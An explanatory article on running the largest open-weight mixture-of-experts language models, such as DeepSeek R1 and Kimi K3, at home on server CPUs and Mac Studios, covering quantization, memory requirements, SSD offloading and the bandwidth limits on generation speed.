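# Running the largest open AI models at home on server CPUs and Mac Studios

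## What these machines are and which models they run

Since early 2025, hobbyists and engineers have been running some of the largest AI language models at home. They use either PCs with server processors and hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory, or Apple's Mac Studio desktops. The models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the trained model as files that anyone can download and run. Companies normally run models of this size in data centres, on graphics processors (GPUs) that have their own fast and expensive memory.

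Running the largest open models at home took off after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on January 20, 2025. *Way to run DeepSeek's 671B AI model without expensive GPUs discovered* (Miron, 2025) describes a machine that could run R1 for a reported $6,000. Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open-weight models, posted the parts list on January 28. The machine had two AMD server processors, 768 gigabytes of memory and no GPU, and it wrote 6 to 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. In the post, which PC Gamer reproduced, Carrigan promised "The actual model, no distillations". In the same weeks the hardware blogger Jeff Geerling, in *How is Deepseek R1 on a Raspberry Pi?*, got just over 4 tokens a second from R1 on a 192-core server processor with 512 gigabytes of memory.

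### The full model and the distilled ones

Carrigan had reason to stress "no distillations", because DeepSeek released six much smaller models with R1 in their names alongside R1 itself. DeepSeek lists them at 1.5, 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1, and says they are models from two older families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, with further training. Distillation here means training a small model on text written by a large one, in this case R1's worked solutions to problems. The small model gains some of the large one's ability but keeps its own structure and size. The 7-billion-parameter version is a Qwen model trained on R1's answers, and an ordinary laptop can run it.

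The small models lose more on some tasks than on others. The table compares full R1's scores, from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with those DeepSeek published for the distilled models. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test. All figures are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt and come from DeepSeek's own testing.

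| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, full (671B) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter model scores 7 points lower than the full model in mathematics and about 9 points lower on the other two tests, a small loss for a model a twentieth of the size. A hobbyist who only wanted help with competition mathematics had little reason to build a server. Models that fit on a laptop or phone lose far more.

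The shared name caused much confusion. Ollama, a popular free program for downloading and running models, labeled the distilled versions "deepseek-r1", which readers complained about in the comments under Geerling's post. Geerling had run the 14-billion-parameter version on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, at about 1.2 tokens a second, but warned that it was not the same as the 671-billion-parameter model. One commenter argued that only the full model is R1. Many early claims to have "run R1 at home" concern a distilled model, so a reported speed is hard to interpret without knowing which model was used.

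### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters, whose values are set by training. The model handles text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The computer writes one token at a time, using the parameters and all the text so far to calculate which token should come next. People therefore measure a home machine's speed in tokens per second. At 7 tokens per second, text appears a little faster than most people read, but R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Guo and colleagues report that this working grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens during training, and 2,000 tokens take nearly five minutes at that speed.

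R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. A dense model, the older and simpler design, uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model is a stack of layers, most of which contain many small sub-networks called experts. In each of these layers, another small network, the router, makes a new selection of a few experts for each token. R1 has the same structure as DeepSeek's earlier model V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts, from which the router selects 8 for each token, and one shared expert that processes every token.

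Hence the two sizes that appear in every description of such a model. Its total parameters are all the numbers in it, 671 billion for R1. Its active parameters are those that the computer uses for any one token, 37 billion for R1, or about one eighteenth of the model by the reckoning in *Assembly of Experts* (2025). The fraction is larger than 8 in 256, which would be one thirty-second, because some of the model works on every token: the shared experts and the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier text. The published figures are enough to work out the split. Let *y* be the parameters in the 256 selectable experts of all layers together and *x* everything else:

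*x* + *y* = 671 billion  
*x* + *y*/32 = 37 billion

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *y* ≈ 654 billion and *x* ≈ 17 billion. Nearly 98 percent of R1 consists of experts that are idle most of the time, and a core of about 17 billion parameters works constantly. Builders who add a graphics card to a server make use of this division, since the small core fits on the card and the experts do not. (Hugging Face's own page lists R1 at 685 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* traces the difference to a 14-billion add-on module, which predicts an additional token ahead.)

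The memory a model needs depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each parameter. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, R1 takes about 671 gigabytes, and Carrigan needed 768 gigabytes of memory to hold it. Quantization reduces the number of bits per parameter, commonly to 4, with some loss of accuracy. Geerling's quantized copy of R1 took about 400 gigabytes.

A model works in two phases that strain a machine differently. In prompt processing, also called prefill, the computer reads the user's input before answering. It can process many tokens at once with the same parameters, so speed depends on how fast the processor can calculate. In generation, also called decode, it writes one token at a time and has to fetch the active parameters from memory again for each. The processor then spends most of its time waiting for data, so speed depends on memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes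 it can read per second. The longer the input is relative to the answer, the more the speed of prompt processing matters. *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026), a guide by Pinggy, a company that sells remote access to home servers, gives the example of a programming assistant that reads 60,000 tokens and writes 200, and so spends most of its time reading.

During both phases, the computer stores intermediate results for the text so far so it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. These results are called keys and values, and they are held in the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and takes up memory on top of the parameters.

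### Why the design made home use possible

The router can pick any expert at any step, so the machine must keep all of them in memory, even though it reads only a few for each token. R1 therefore needs an enormous amount of memory, but that memory can be fairly slow. GPU memory is very fast but expensive, and each GPU has only a small amount. According to Miron, enough GPUs to hold R1 at 8 bits would cost over $100,000. Ordinary memory modules are slower and cheaper per gigabyte, and a server board holds two dozen of them.

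Dense models lack this advantage and run much more slowly. Meta's largest Llama model has 405 billion parameters, about 40 percent fewer than R1, but the computer must read all of them for every token, eleven times as many as the 37 billion it reads for R1. Pinggy reports 2.9 tokens a second for the Llama model on a Mac Studio with Apple's M3 Ultra chip, where R1 reached 17 to 18. *High-Bandwidth AMD Server Build for Local LLM Inference*, an anonymous hobbyist guide, gives about 1 token a second for dense models of this size on a server with two AMD processors and 24 memory modules, much the same machine as Carrigan's. R1 is therefore six to eight times faster than these dense models on the same kind of hardware. The comparisons are loose because different people took the measurements, but the gap is far too wide for differences in method to explain. A dense version of R1 would have fitted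 into the same memory but run too slowly to be worth using.

The advantage is mainly for a single user, whose home machine can skip most of the experts at each step. If a machine serves many people at once, their tokens go to different experts, and it soon has to read nearly the whole model at each step. If each token used a random 1/32 of the experts in a layer, 64 simultaneous tokens would use 1 − (31/32)^64, or about 87 percent, of them. A data centre can handle this because it has fast memory and spreads the reading over all 64 users.

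### The two families and their software

Server processors, mostly AMD's EPYC line, suit the task because they read from many memory modules in parallel: Carrigan's two chips had 24 channels to memory between them, where a desktop PC usually has two. The Mac Studio gets its bandwidth from unified memory, a single fast pool that the chip's CPU and GPU share, so that the GPU can work on a model far too large for any ordinary graphics card. Apple has sold it with up to 512 gigabytes. Owners of both kinds of machine rely on free software:

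- llama.cpp runs quantized models on almost any processor, and Carrigan used it on his server.
- MLX is Apple's own machine-learning library for its chips, and on a Mac it is usually faster than llama.cpp.
- KTransformers splits a mixture-of-experts model between a server's CPU, which handles the experts, and a graphics card, which handles the rest.
- Exo links several computers, most often Macs, so that they run one model together.

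### The largest open models since R1

Developers of open-weight models have kept to the mixture-of-experts design and made it much larger.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
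| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 2026 | about 743 billion | about 40 billion | 5.4% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |

Most of these counts come from the developers' own model pages: DeepSeek's for V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and Qwen's for Alibaba's model. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) gives a round 1 trillion, and the more precise figures come from a survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). V4-Pro has grown slightly since its preview. SemiAnalysis notes that the page for the finished version of August 2026 lists 1.7 trillion. The GLM-5.3 row is the least certain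 because it relies on Pinggy's guide, which gives 743 billion in one place and 754 billion in another. The same guide lists the preceding GLM-5.2 at 743 billion, with 40 billion active.

Alibaba's downloadable model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, differs slightly from Qwen3.8-Max, the hosted version it sells. The downloadable model handles only text and always reasons before it answers, while Qwen3.8-Max also accepts images and can answer without reasoning first.

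Releases have continued through the autumn. Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*, the company presents two linked Mac Studios as a way to run it, so a large developer now treats this hardware as a normal place to run its model. The French company Mistral has published the weights of a model with about 1 trillion parameters, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Moonshot AI may have released Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, with the same 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters as K3. That report comes from an AI-written blog post, *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026), and needs confirmation from Moonshot.

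The largest open models match frontier models in size but, by their developers' measurements, come only fairly close in performance. In Qwen's own comparison, Qwen3.8-Max solves 67.7 percent of SWE-bench Pro, a test of software-engineering tasks, while Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, solves 80.0 percent. Qwen3.8-Max is ahead on a few of the other tests and behind on most.

A model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters affect how fast it runs. Kimi K2 has about 50% more total parameters than R1 but uses fewer per token, so in principle it runs no slower on a machine with enough memory. Kimi K3 has four times R1's total parameters and nearly three times its active parameters. Its official files take up 1.56 terabytes, about three times the memory of the largest Mac Studio.

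## Fitting the model into memory

A home machine can run a model at a useful speed only if the model fits into its memory. The amount it needs is:

memory = total parameters × bits per parameter / 8 + KV cache + overhead

Dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes, so a billion parameters at 8 bits take up one gigabyte. Overhead is the working space that the operating system and the software need for themselves. For R1's 671 billion parameters, the first term gives these sizes:

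| Average bits per parameter | Size of R1 | Machine that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,342 GB | none with 768 GB or less |
| 8 | 671 GB | server with 768 GB |
| 4.82 | 404 GB | server or Mac Studio with 512 GB |
| 2.70 | 227 GB | workstation PC with 256 GB |

DeepSeek published R1 at 8 bits, so a 16-bit copy is twice the size and no more accurate. The uneven averages in the last two rows are for files that hobbyists have run, and come from *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the telephone company China Unicom.

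Sizes quoted online are often 7 percent too low because people mix up two definitions of a gigabyte. For files it usually means a billion bytes, while for memory it means 1,073,741,824. Hobbyists commonly describe the smallest R1 file in the table as 212 gigabytes and 2.51 bits per weight, as in *DeepSeek Deep Dive R1 at Home!*, a February 2025 thread on the hardware forum Level1Techs. The program's readout in the same thread is 211 of the larger units, which is 227 billion bytes and 2.70 bits per weight. Memory is sold in the larger unit, so a 512-gigabyte Mac holds 550 billion bytes and a 768-gigabyte server holds 825 billion.

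The KV cache's size is harder to predict than that of the weights (the stored parameters) because it depends on the software as well as the text. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Zhao and colleagues list about 190 gigabytes on top of the weights, whichever version of R1 they load. On those figures, the 4-bit version would not fit on a 512-gigabyte machine. Yet Pinggy describes a reviewer who ran that version, a 404-gigabyte model, on a Mac Studio with 448 gigabytes set aside for it. A likely reason is that llama.cpp could not yet compress R1's cache well in early 2025, a shortcoming mentioned in the Level1Techs thread.

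Users can also quantize the cache itself, which llama.cpp normally stores at 16 bits per number. Unsloth, a company that makes many of the quantized files hobbyists download, calculates in its guide *GLM-5.3* (2026) that a format of about 5 bits allows a text 3.2 times as long in the same space. Unsloth asks for 245 gigabytes of memory to run a 239-gigabyte file, which leaves little for the cache. A buyer who wants to give the model long documents should plan for considerably more memory.

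### How quantization divides up the bits

The simplest 4-bit format in llama.cpp divides parameters into blocks of 32 (Unsloth, 2026). Each block has one 16-bit scale factor, and each parameter is stored as a whole number with 16 possible values. To use a parameter, the computer multiplies its whole number by the block's scale. A block therefore takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 per parameter, which is one reason "4-bit" files are larger than 4 bits would suggest. At 2 bits, each parameter has only four possible values within its block, so the rounding errors are much larger.

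Some parts of a model tolerate those errors better than others, so hobbyists use files that mix several precisions. An error in the attention layers or the shared experts affects everything the model writes, while an error in a selectable expert matters only when the router picks that expert. The selectable experts make up about 98 percent of R1, so almost all the savings come from compressing them. Keeping the remaining 17 billion parameters at 6 bits instead of 2 adds only 8.5 gigabytes to a file of more than 200.

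Zhao and colleagues list how many bits each part of the model gets in each file they tested. Unsloth's 2-bit version of R1 stores nearly all the selectable experts at 2 bits, with about 5 percent of one of their three matrices at 3 bits. It uses 4 to 6 bits for the attention layers, the shared experts and the final layer, which turns the model's calculations into a choice of token. llama.cpp's standard 2-bit recipe gives more bits to some of the experts and cuts several attention matrices to 2 or 3 bits. Its file is 8 percent larger than Unsloth's and, as the benchmarks below indicate, probably much worse.

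How the parameters are rounded matters as well. Companies such as Unsloth run sample texts through the model to find out which parameters affect the output most, then round those more carefully. In its guide to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Unsloth compares its smallest file with a slightly larger one made by someone else. On perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text (1 is perfect), the unquantized K3 scores 1.46, Unsloth's file 2.58 and the other file 54.56. Unsloth has an obvious interest in that result, but the difference is so large that one clearly can't tell much about a file from the label "1-bit" without also knowing who made it and how.

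### What fewer bits cost in quality

Unsloth publishes what it calls top-1 accuracy for each of its GLM-5.3 files. This appears to be the figure that llama.cpp's documentation defines as the percentage of cases in which the quantized and original models rank the same token first. A score of 90 percent means that they would choose different next tokens one time in ten. The name is misleading because the test has no right answers. The average bits per parameter in the table are calculated from the file size and the model's 744 billion parameters.

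| File label | Size | Average bits | Same first choice as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit (IQ1_S) | 217 GB | 2.3 | 72.6% |
| 2-bit (IQ2_M) | 239 GB | 2.6 | 78.5% |
| 2-bit (Q2_K_XL) | 254 GB | 2.7 | 80.9% |
| 3-bit (IQ3_XXS) | 282 GB | 3.0 | 84.2% |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_XL) | 343 GB | 3.7 | 88.9% |
| 4-bit (IQ4_XS) | 365 GB | 3.9 | 90.6% |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_XL) | 467 GB | 5.0 | 94.3% |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_XL) | 563 GB | 6.0 | 95.8% |
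| 6-bit (Q6_K_XL) | 684 GB | 7.4 | 96.6% |

The "1-bit" file averages more than 2 bits because the label describes only the most heavily compressed parts. Agreement falls slowly as the files shrink to the larger 4-bit version, then quickly below that size. Going from the 5-bit file to that 4-bit file saves 95 gigabytes and lowers agreement by 1.5 points, while going from the 4-bit file to the smaller 2-bit file saves 229 gigabytes and lowers it by nearly 16.

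A different token isn't always harmful. When two words would serve equally well, a tiny rounding error can swap them, which is probably why even the 6-bit file disagrees with the original 3 percent of the time. Benchmarks with right answers test the damage more directly. Zhao and colleagues ran nine of them on R1, using DeepSeek's own online service as the 8-bit reference. They have an interest in promoting their own 3-bit recipe, but no evident stake in the other files.

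| R1 version | Average bits | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Weighted average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 64.2 | 85.8 |
| llama.cpp 4-bit | 4.82 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 85.2 |
| llama.cpp 3-bit | 3.81 | 72.5 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 84.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues' 3-bit | 3.59 | 75.4 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 85.5 |
| Unsloth 2-bit | 2.70 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 85.0 |

Most of these differences are too small to be meaningful. AIME has only 30 questions, and a single version's scores varied by 3 to 6 points between attempts. At 4 bits, R1 is about as good as the original on these tests. The Unsloth file does surprisingly well for a file a third the size of the original, and scores higher on average than llama.cpp's larger 3-bit file.

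llama.cpp's standard 2-bit recipe did far worse. Zhao and colleagues tried it on V3, R1's predecessor, which lacks its training in reasoning. V3's AIME score fell from 38.3 to 15.4 and its weighted average from 75.5 to 68.7, although at 4 bits V3 had lost nothing. On the March 2025 version of V3, AIME fell from 57.9 to 31.3. Since they tested Unsloth's 2-bit recipe only on R1 and the standard one only on V3, part of the contrast may lie in the models. The most plausible explanation is still the one the recipes suggest, that cutting the attention layers does much more harm than cutting the experts.

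The near-perfect score of the 2-bit R1 does not prove that 2 bits are enough. Three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge make up about half of the weighted average, and knowledge survives quantization well. As Unsloth points out, quantization also turns some right answers wrong and some wrong ones right, and the score shows only the net change. The test questions are also short. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* uses real inputs of up to about 30,000 tokens and finds that quantized models drift further from the original on these than on the short Wikipedia passages most testers use.

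Drift matters most when a model works alone through a long series of steps. Unsloth compared 32 tokens of output from quantized and original versions of Qwen3.8-27B, a small dense model, on 300 prompts, many of them from programming tests. The larger 2-bit version matched the original in about 25 percent of cases, and the next size down in less than 10 percent. One version that matched the original on 77 percent of single tokens did so only 8 percent of the time over 32 tokens. Versions smaller than the larger 2-bit one tended to repeat themselves endlessly, return empty answers or fail to call tools. Unsloth advises against using 1-bit files for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and recommends 1-bit files at most for short factual questions.

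Such compression probably degrades a model of 27 billion parameters more than one of 700 billion, and the methods keep improving. In November 2026 Unsloth reported that its new 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 65.8 percent of DeepSWE, a test of programming agents. This seems to contradict a general warning against 1-bit agents, but Unsloth was reporting on its own file. Independent tests of the largest models at 1 or 2 bits on long tasks would be stronger evidence than any of these figures. Until someone runs them, 4 bits is the safe choice, 3 bits is reasonable, and whether to go lower depends on the model and how it was compressed.

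### Leaving part of the model on an SSD

A model that is too large for memory can still run because llama.cpp uses memory mapping, which has the operating system treat the model file on the drive as if it were already in memory. When the calculation reaches a parameter that isn't in memory, the processor pauses while the operating system fetches the piece of the file that contains it. When memory is full, the system discards pieces that the program hasn't used recently. It doesn't need to write them back, since the file on the drive is still complete, so the method causes no wear on the SSD. A large swap file, the usual way of extending memory onto a drive, does write to it, and *DeepSeek Deep Dive R1 at Home!* reports that swapping was also much slower.

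Pinggy reports one such run on a machine with 96 gigabytes of memory and a 24-gigabyte graphics card, which together held a little over half of the 2-bit R1 file. The model wrote about 1.3 tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of text in its cache and 1.0 with 16,000. At those rates, a 2,000-token answer takes 26 to 33 minutes. The same version of R1 wrote 8.4 tokens a second on the Level1Techs machine, whose 256 gigabytes of memory held the entire file.

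A rough calculation gives the same speed. The selectable experts that R1 uses for one token hold about 20 billion parameters, which take up 7 gigabytes at 2.7 bits each. If half of those parameters are not in memory, the computer must read about 3.5 gigabytes from the SSD for every token. The SSD in Pinggy's example delivered 2 to 5 gigabytes a second, which allows 0.6 to 1.4 tokens a second.

Faster drives help less than one would expect. The Level1Techs hobbyist combined four fast SSDs into one array that read 17.8 gigabytes a second at random and more than 40 in sequence. In a test that imitated llama.cpp's memory mapping, the array read only about 1.4 gigabytes a second, compared with 225 to 250 for the machine's memory. The operating system fetches the data in many small pieces, and handling the separate requests takes longer than reading the data. In actual use, four drives were not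 significantly faster than one, and the hobbyist advised buying more memory instead. Software that bypasses the operating system's file handling could recover some of the lost speed.

The newest models make the fallback even slower because they use more parameters per token. In *Kimi K3 GGUF*, Faizee mentions a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory that runs Kimi K3 from a 2-terabyte SSD. Even in its smallest version, K3 needs about 22 gigabytes of parameters for each token, which a drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second would take over four seconds to supply. Running from an SSD is good enough for a single question left to run overnight, or for trying out a model before buying the memory for it.

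### Which 2026 models still fit

R1 fit comfortably in the machines of early 2025. The largest open model is now four times R1's size, while the largest Mac Studio still has 512 gigabytes of memory. For each large 2026 model, the table lists the best version that leaves some room for a cache. The GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 versions come from Unsloth's guides, and the other file sizes come from Pinggy. An asterisk marks a size calculated from the parameter count.

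| Model | Complete published model | Best fit in 512 GB | Best fit in 768 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (744 billion) | 756 GB | 4 bits, 365–467 GB | 6 bits, 684 GB |
| Muse Spark Open (816 billion) | 816 GB at 8 bits* | 4 bits, 400–490 GB* | 6 bits, 610 GB* |
| Kimi K2.7-Code (1 trillion) | 595 GB | 3 bits, 385–470 GB | complete |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | 862 GB | 2 bits, 400 GB* | 3 bits, 600 GB* |
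| Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion) | 1.3 TB at 4 bits* | none | 2 bits, 600 GB* |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 1.56 TB | none | 2 bits, 711 GB |

Only GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open fit on a 512-gigabyte machine at 4 bits, and at the upper end of their size ranges they leave little space for text. macOS also limits the GPU to part of the memory unless the owner changes a setting. A 768-gigabyte server can also hold Kimi K2.7-Code at 4 bits, but V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max and K3 are too large for either machine. The calculated entries for V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max show what would fit if someone made a good file of that size. Pinggy found no Unsloth version of Qwen3.8-Max at the beginning of September.

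Moonshot AI's K3 is the hardest model to fit. The smallest file in Unsloth's guide takes 594 gigabytes and has 79 percent agreement with the original. The smallest 2-bit file takes 711 gigabytes and has 84 percent agreement. Both are too large for a Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory. The next file up has 90 percent agreement but takes 861 gigabytes, too large for the server. Unsloth was trying to shrink the model enough for a single Mac but had not managed it without damaging the output.

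Developers also now make the easy reductions in size themselves, before release. DeepSeek published R1 at 8 bits, so hobbyists could nearly halve it with almost no loss of quality. Moonshot now publishes the experts of its Kimi models at 4 bits, and DeepSeek does the same with V4-Pro. Unsloth's guide to Kimi K2.6 lists the complete trillion-parameter model at 610 gigabytes, less than R1 at its published precision. K3's nominal 4-bit file is 50 gigabytes smaller than its lossless one. Shrinking these models substantially further means accepting a rapid loss of quality.

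Smaller models have improved enough to make some of this compression unnecessary. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash* describes a 320-billion-parameter model that, according to the company, outperforms GLM-5.2, which has more than twice as many parameters. At 3 bits, the smaller model runs on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. Pinggy recommends choosing the largest model whose 4-bit version fits, rather than a larger one at 2 bits.

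For a 768-gigabyte server in late 2026, that rule favours GLM-5.3 at 6 bits over K3 at 2 bits. At full precision, the two models are almost level on programming in the comparison that Unsloth reproduces. GLM-5.3 scores 66.9 percent on DeepSWE and 88.2 percent on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while K3 scores 67.5 and 88.3 percent. K3 at 2 bits picks a different token from the full-precision model about one time in six, and it would have to lose almost nothing in programming ability to stay ahead.

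## What limits the speed

For each token it writes, the computer has to read every active parameter from memory again, because the processor's own cache holds only a tiny fraction of them. Generation therefore has a maximum speed, the bandwidth ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

R1 has 37 billion active parameters, which take up 20.8 gigabytes at 4.5 bits (0.5625 bytes) each. A machine must read all of them to generate each token, so one that reads 400 gigabytes a second can generate at most about 19 tokens a second.

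Calculation takes much less time than reading from memory. The processor does one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, or about 74 billion operations per token. At 5 trillion operations a second, that takes 15 milliseconds, while the reading takes 52. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) counts only the longer of the two times, since a processor can calculate while it reads.

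At 4 bits per parameter, generation involves about four operations for each byte read. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a CPU that does 1 trillion operations a second and reads 50 gigabytes a second, which needs 20 operations per byte to stay busy. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, put the figure for current CPUs at around 50. Most of the processor's arithmetic capacity is therefore idle during generation, and a faster processor with the same memory would not generate text any faster.

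The table gives the maximum speed of several models at 4.5 bits per weight on a machine that reads 400 gigabytes a second and on one that reads 819, the bandwidth of Apple's M3 Ultra. The speeds are calculated as if every model fit into memory, but the largest ones do not.

| Model | Active parameters | Read per token | Ceiling at 400 GB/s | Ceiling at 819 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 18 GB | 22 | 45 |
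| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 21 GB | 19 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 28 GB | 15 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 59 GB | 7 | 14 |
| Llama (dense) | 405 billion | 228 GB | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The ceiling can also be used to check reported speeds. Pinggy reports 2.9 tokens a second for the Llama model on an M3 Ultra. The ceiling at 8 bits is 2.0, so the reviewer must have used a smaller version.

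### Why real machines stay below the ceiling

R1 generates 17 to 18 tokens a second on the same Mac, less than half of its ceiling. Part of the loss occurs because the software rarely reaches the advertised peak memory bandwidth, as it also has to unpack the compressed parameters. Wang and colleagues tested this on a server with two AMD processors and a nominal bandwidth of 1,228 gigabytes a second. These processors cannot calculate directly with the 8-bit numbers in which DeepSeek published R1, so the software must convert them first. The server read 678 gigabytes a second with a standard conversion routine and 947, or 77 percent of the peak, with a shorter one.

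Wang and colleagues estimate that KTransformers, a program that splits a model between the CPU and graphics card, uses about 50 percent of the available memory bandwidth. It wrote 16 tokens a second with a 4-bit model of R1's size, and spent 74 percent of the time on the experts in the CPU's memory. For each token, it therefore read about 10 gigabytes of experts in 46 milliseconds, or 221 gigabytes a second.

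Small experts make high bandwidth harder to reach, because each operation has a fixed start-up time. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Lan, 2026) timed the expert calculations of four small models on Apple's M4 Max chip, which has a nominal bandwidth of 546 gigabytes a second. With two tokens at a time, llama.cpp reached only 131 to 250 gigabytes a second. Pinggy's figures fit this pattern. If the dense Llama model was stored at about 4.5 bits per weight, it ran at 80 percent of its ceiling, compared with less than 50 percent for R1.

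Processor cores also spend time waiting for each other. R1 has 61 layers, and each needs the result of the one before. Within a layer, many cores share the work on the experts, and an expert's last matrix needs the output of its first two. KTransformers makes all the cores wait until the first two matrices of every expert are done. Wang and colleagues let the cores start on an expert's last matrix as soon as that expert's first two are done. Together with other changes, this raised the speed of 4-bit R1 from 22 to 28 tokens a second on the same server.

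Using a graphics card adds another delay. In Wang and colleagues' server, the card spends about 350 microseconds per layer on attention, then the CPU spends about 450 on the experts. Neither can start until the other finishes, so the server's main memory is idle over 40 percent of the time.

### The growing cost of a long text

For each new token, the computer must read the KV cache as well as the parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts R1's compressed cache at 70 kilobytes per token of text, compared with 516 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. After 32,000 tokens, R1's cache is 2.2 gigabytes. At a memory bandwidth of 400 gigabytes a second, this lowers the maximum speed from 19 tokens a second to 17. After 128,000 tokens, the cache is 9 gigabytes and the maximum speed is 13 tokens a second.

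These figures apply only if the software supports the compression. The China Unicom researchers give a figure of 190 gigabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, about 85 times what the compressed cache needs. If all 190 gigabytes were cache and the computer had to read it for every token, R1 could write no more than 2 tokens a second.

Compression saves memory but adds arithmetic. Erdil notes that it makes the attention calculation about four times as large during generation. By his formula, R1, with 61 layers and 128 attention heads (parallel units that compare the new token with the earlier text), needs 16 million operations per new token for each token already in the text:

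4 × 61 layers × 128 heads × 512 numbers per head ≈ 16 million

After 32,000 tokens this comes to 512 billion operations, seven times as many as the parameters require. A processor that does 5 trillion operations a second then needs 0.12 seconds per token, which limits it to 8 or 9 tokens a second however fast its memory is. At 26 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic still takes less time than reading from memory. If the text is long enough, arithmetic can therefore limit a CPU without a graphics card even during generation.

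### Why reading a prompt is slow

When the computer processes a prompt, it uses each parameter it reads for hundreds of tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. R1 needs about 74 billion operations per token, or 740 trillion for a prompt of 10,000 tokens, not counting attention. That takes about 150 seconds at 5 trillion operations a second and 28 seconds at 26 trillion.

Memory bandwidth matters much less for prompt processing. If the software splits the prompt into pieces of 512 tokens, it reads nearly the whole 377-gigabyte model 20 times. At 400 gigabytes a second, these reads take 19 seconds, most of which can overlap with the arithmetic.

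Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the work on the parameters but quadruples the work on attention, because the computer compares each token with all the earlier ones. The table applies Erdil's formula to R1, using the ordinary form of attention, which needs a quarter as many operations as the compressed form. Operations are in trillions, and the times assume that the processor always runs at full speed.

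| Prompt | Operations for parameters | Operations for attention | Time at 5 trillion/s | Time at 26 trillion/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 740 | 200 | 3 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 32,000 tokens | 2,370 | 2,050 | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 60,000 tokens | 4,440 | 7,200 | 39 minutes | 7 minutes |

The last row matches Pinggy's example of a programming assistant, whose 200-token answer would take only 20 seconds to generate even at 10 tokens a second. These machines generate text at a tolerable speed but process prompts slowly, so a user who submits a long document can wait minutes for the first word. The wait is shorter for follow-up questions if the software keeps the KV cache, because it then processes only the new text.

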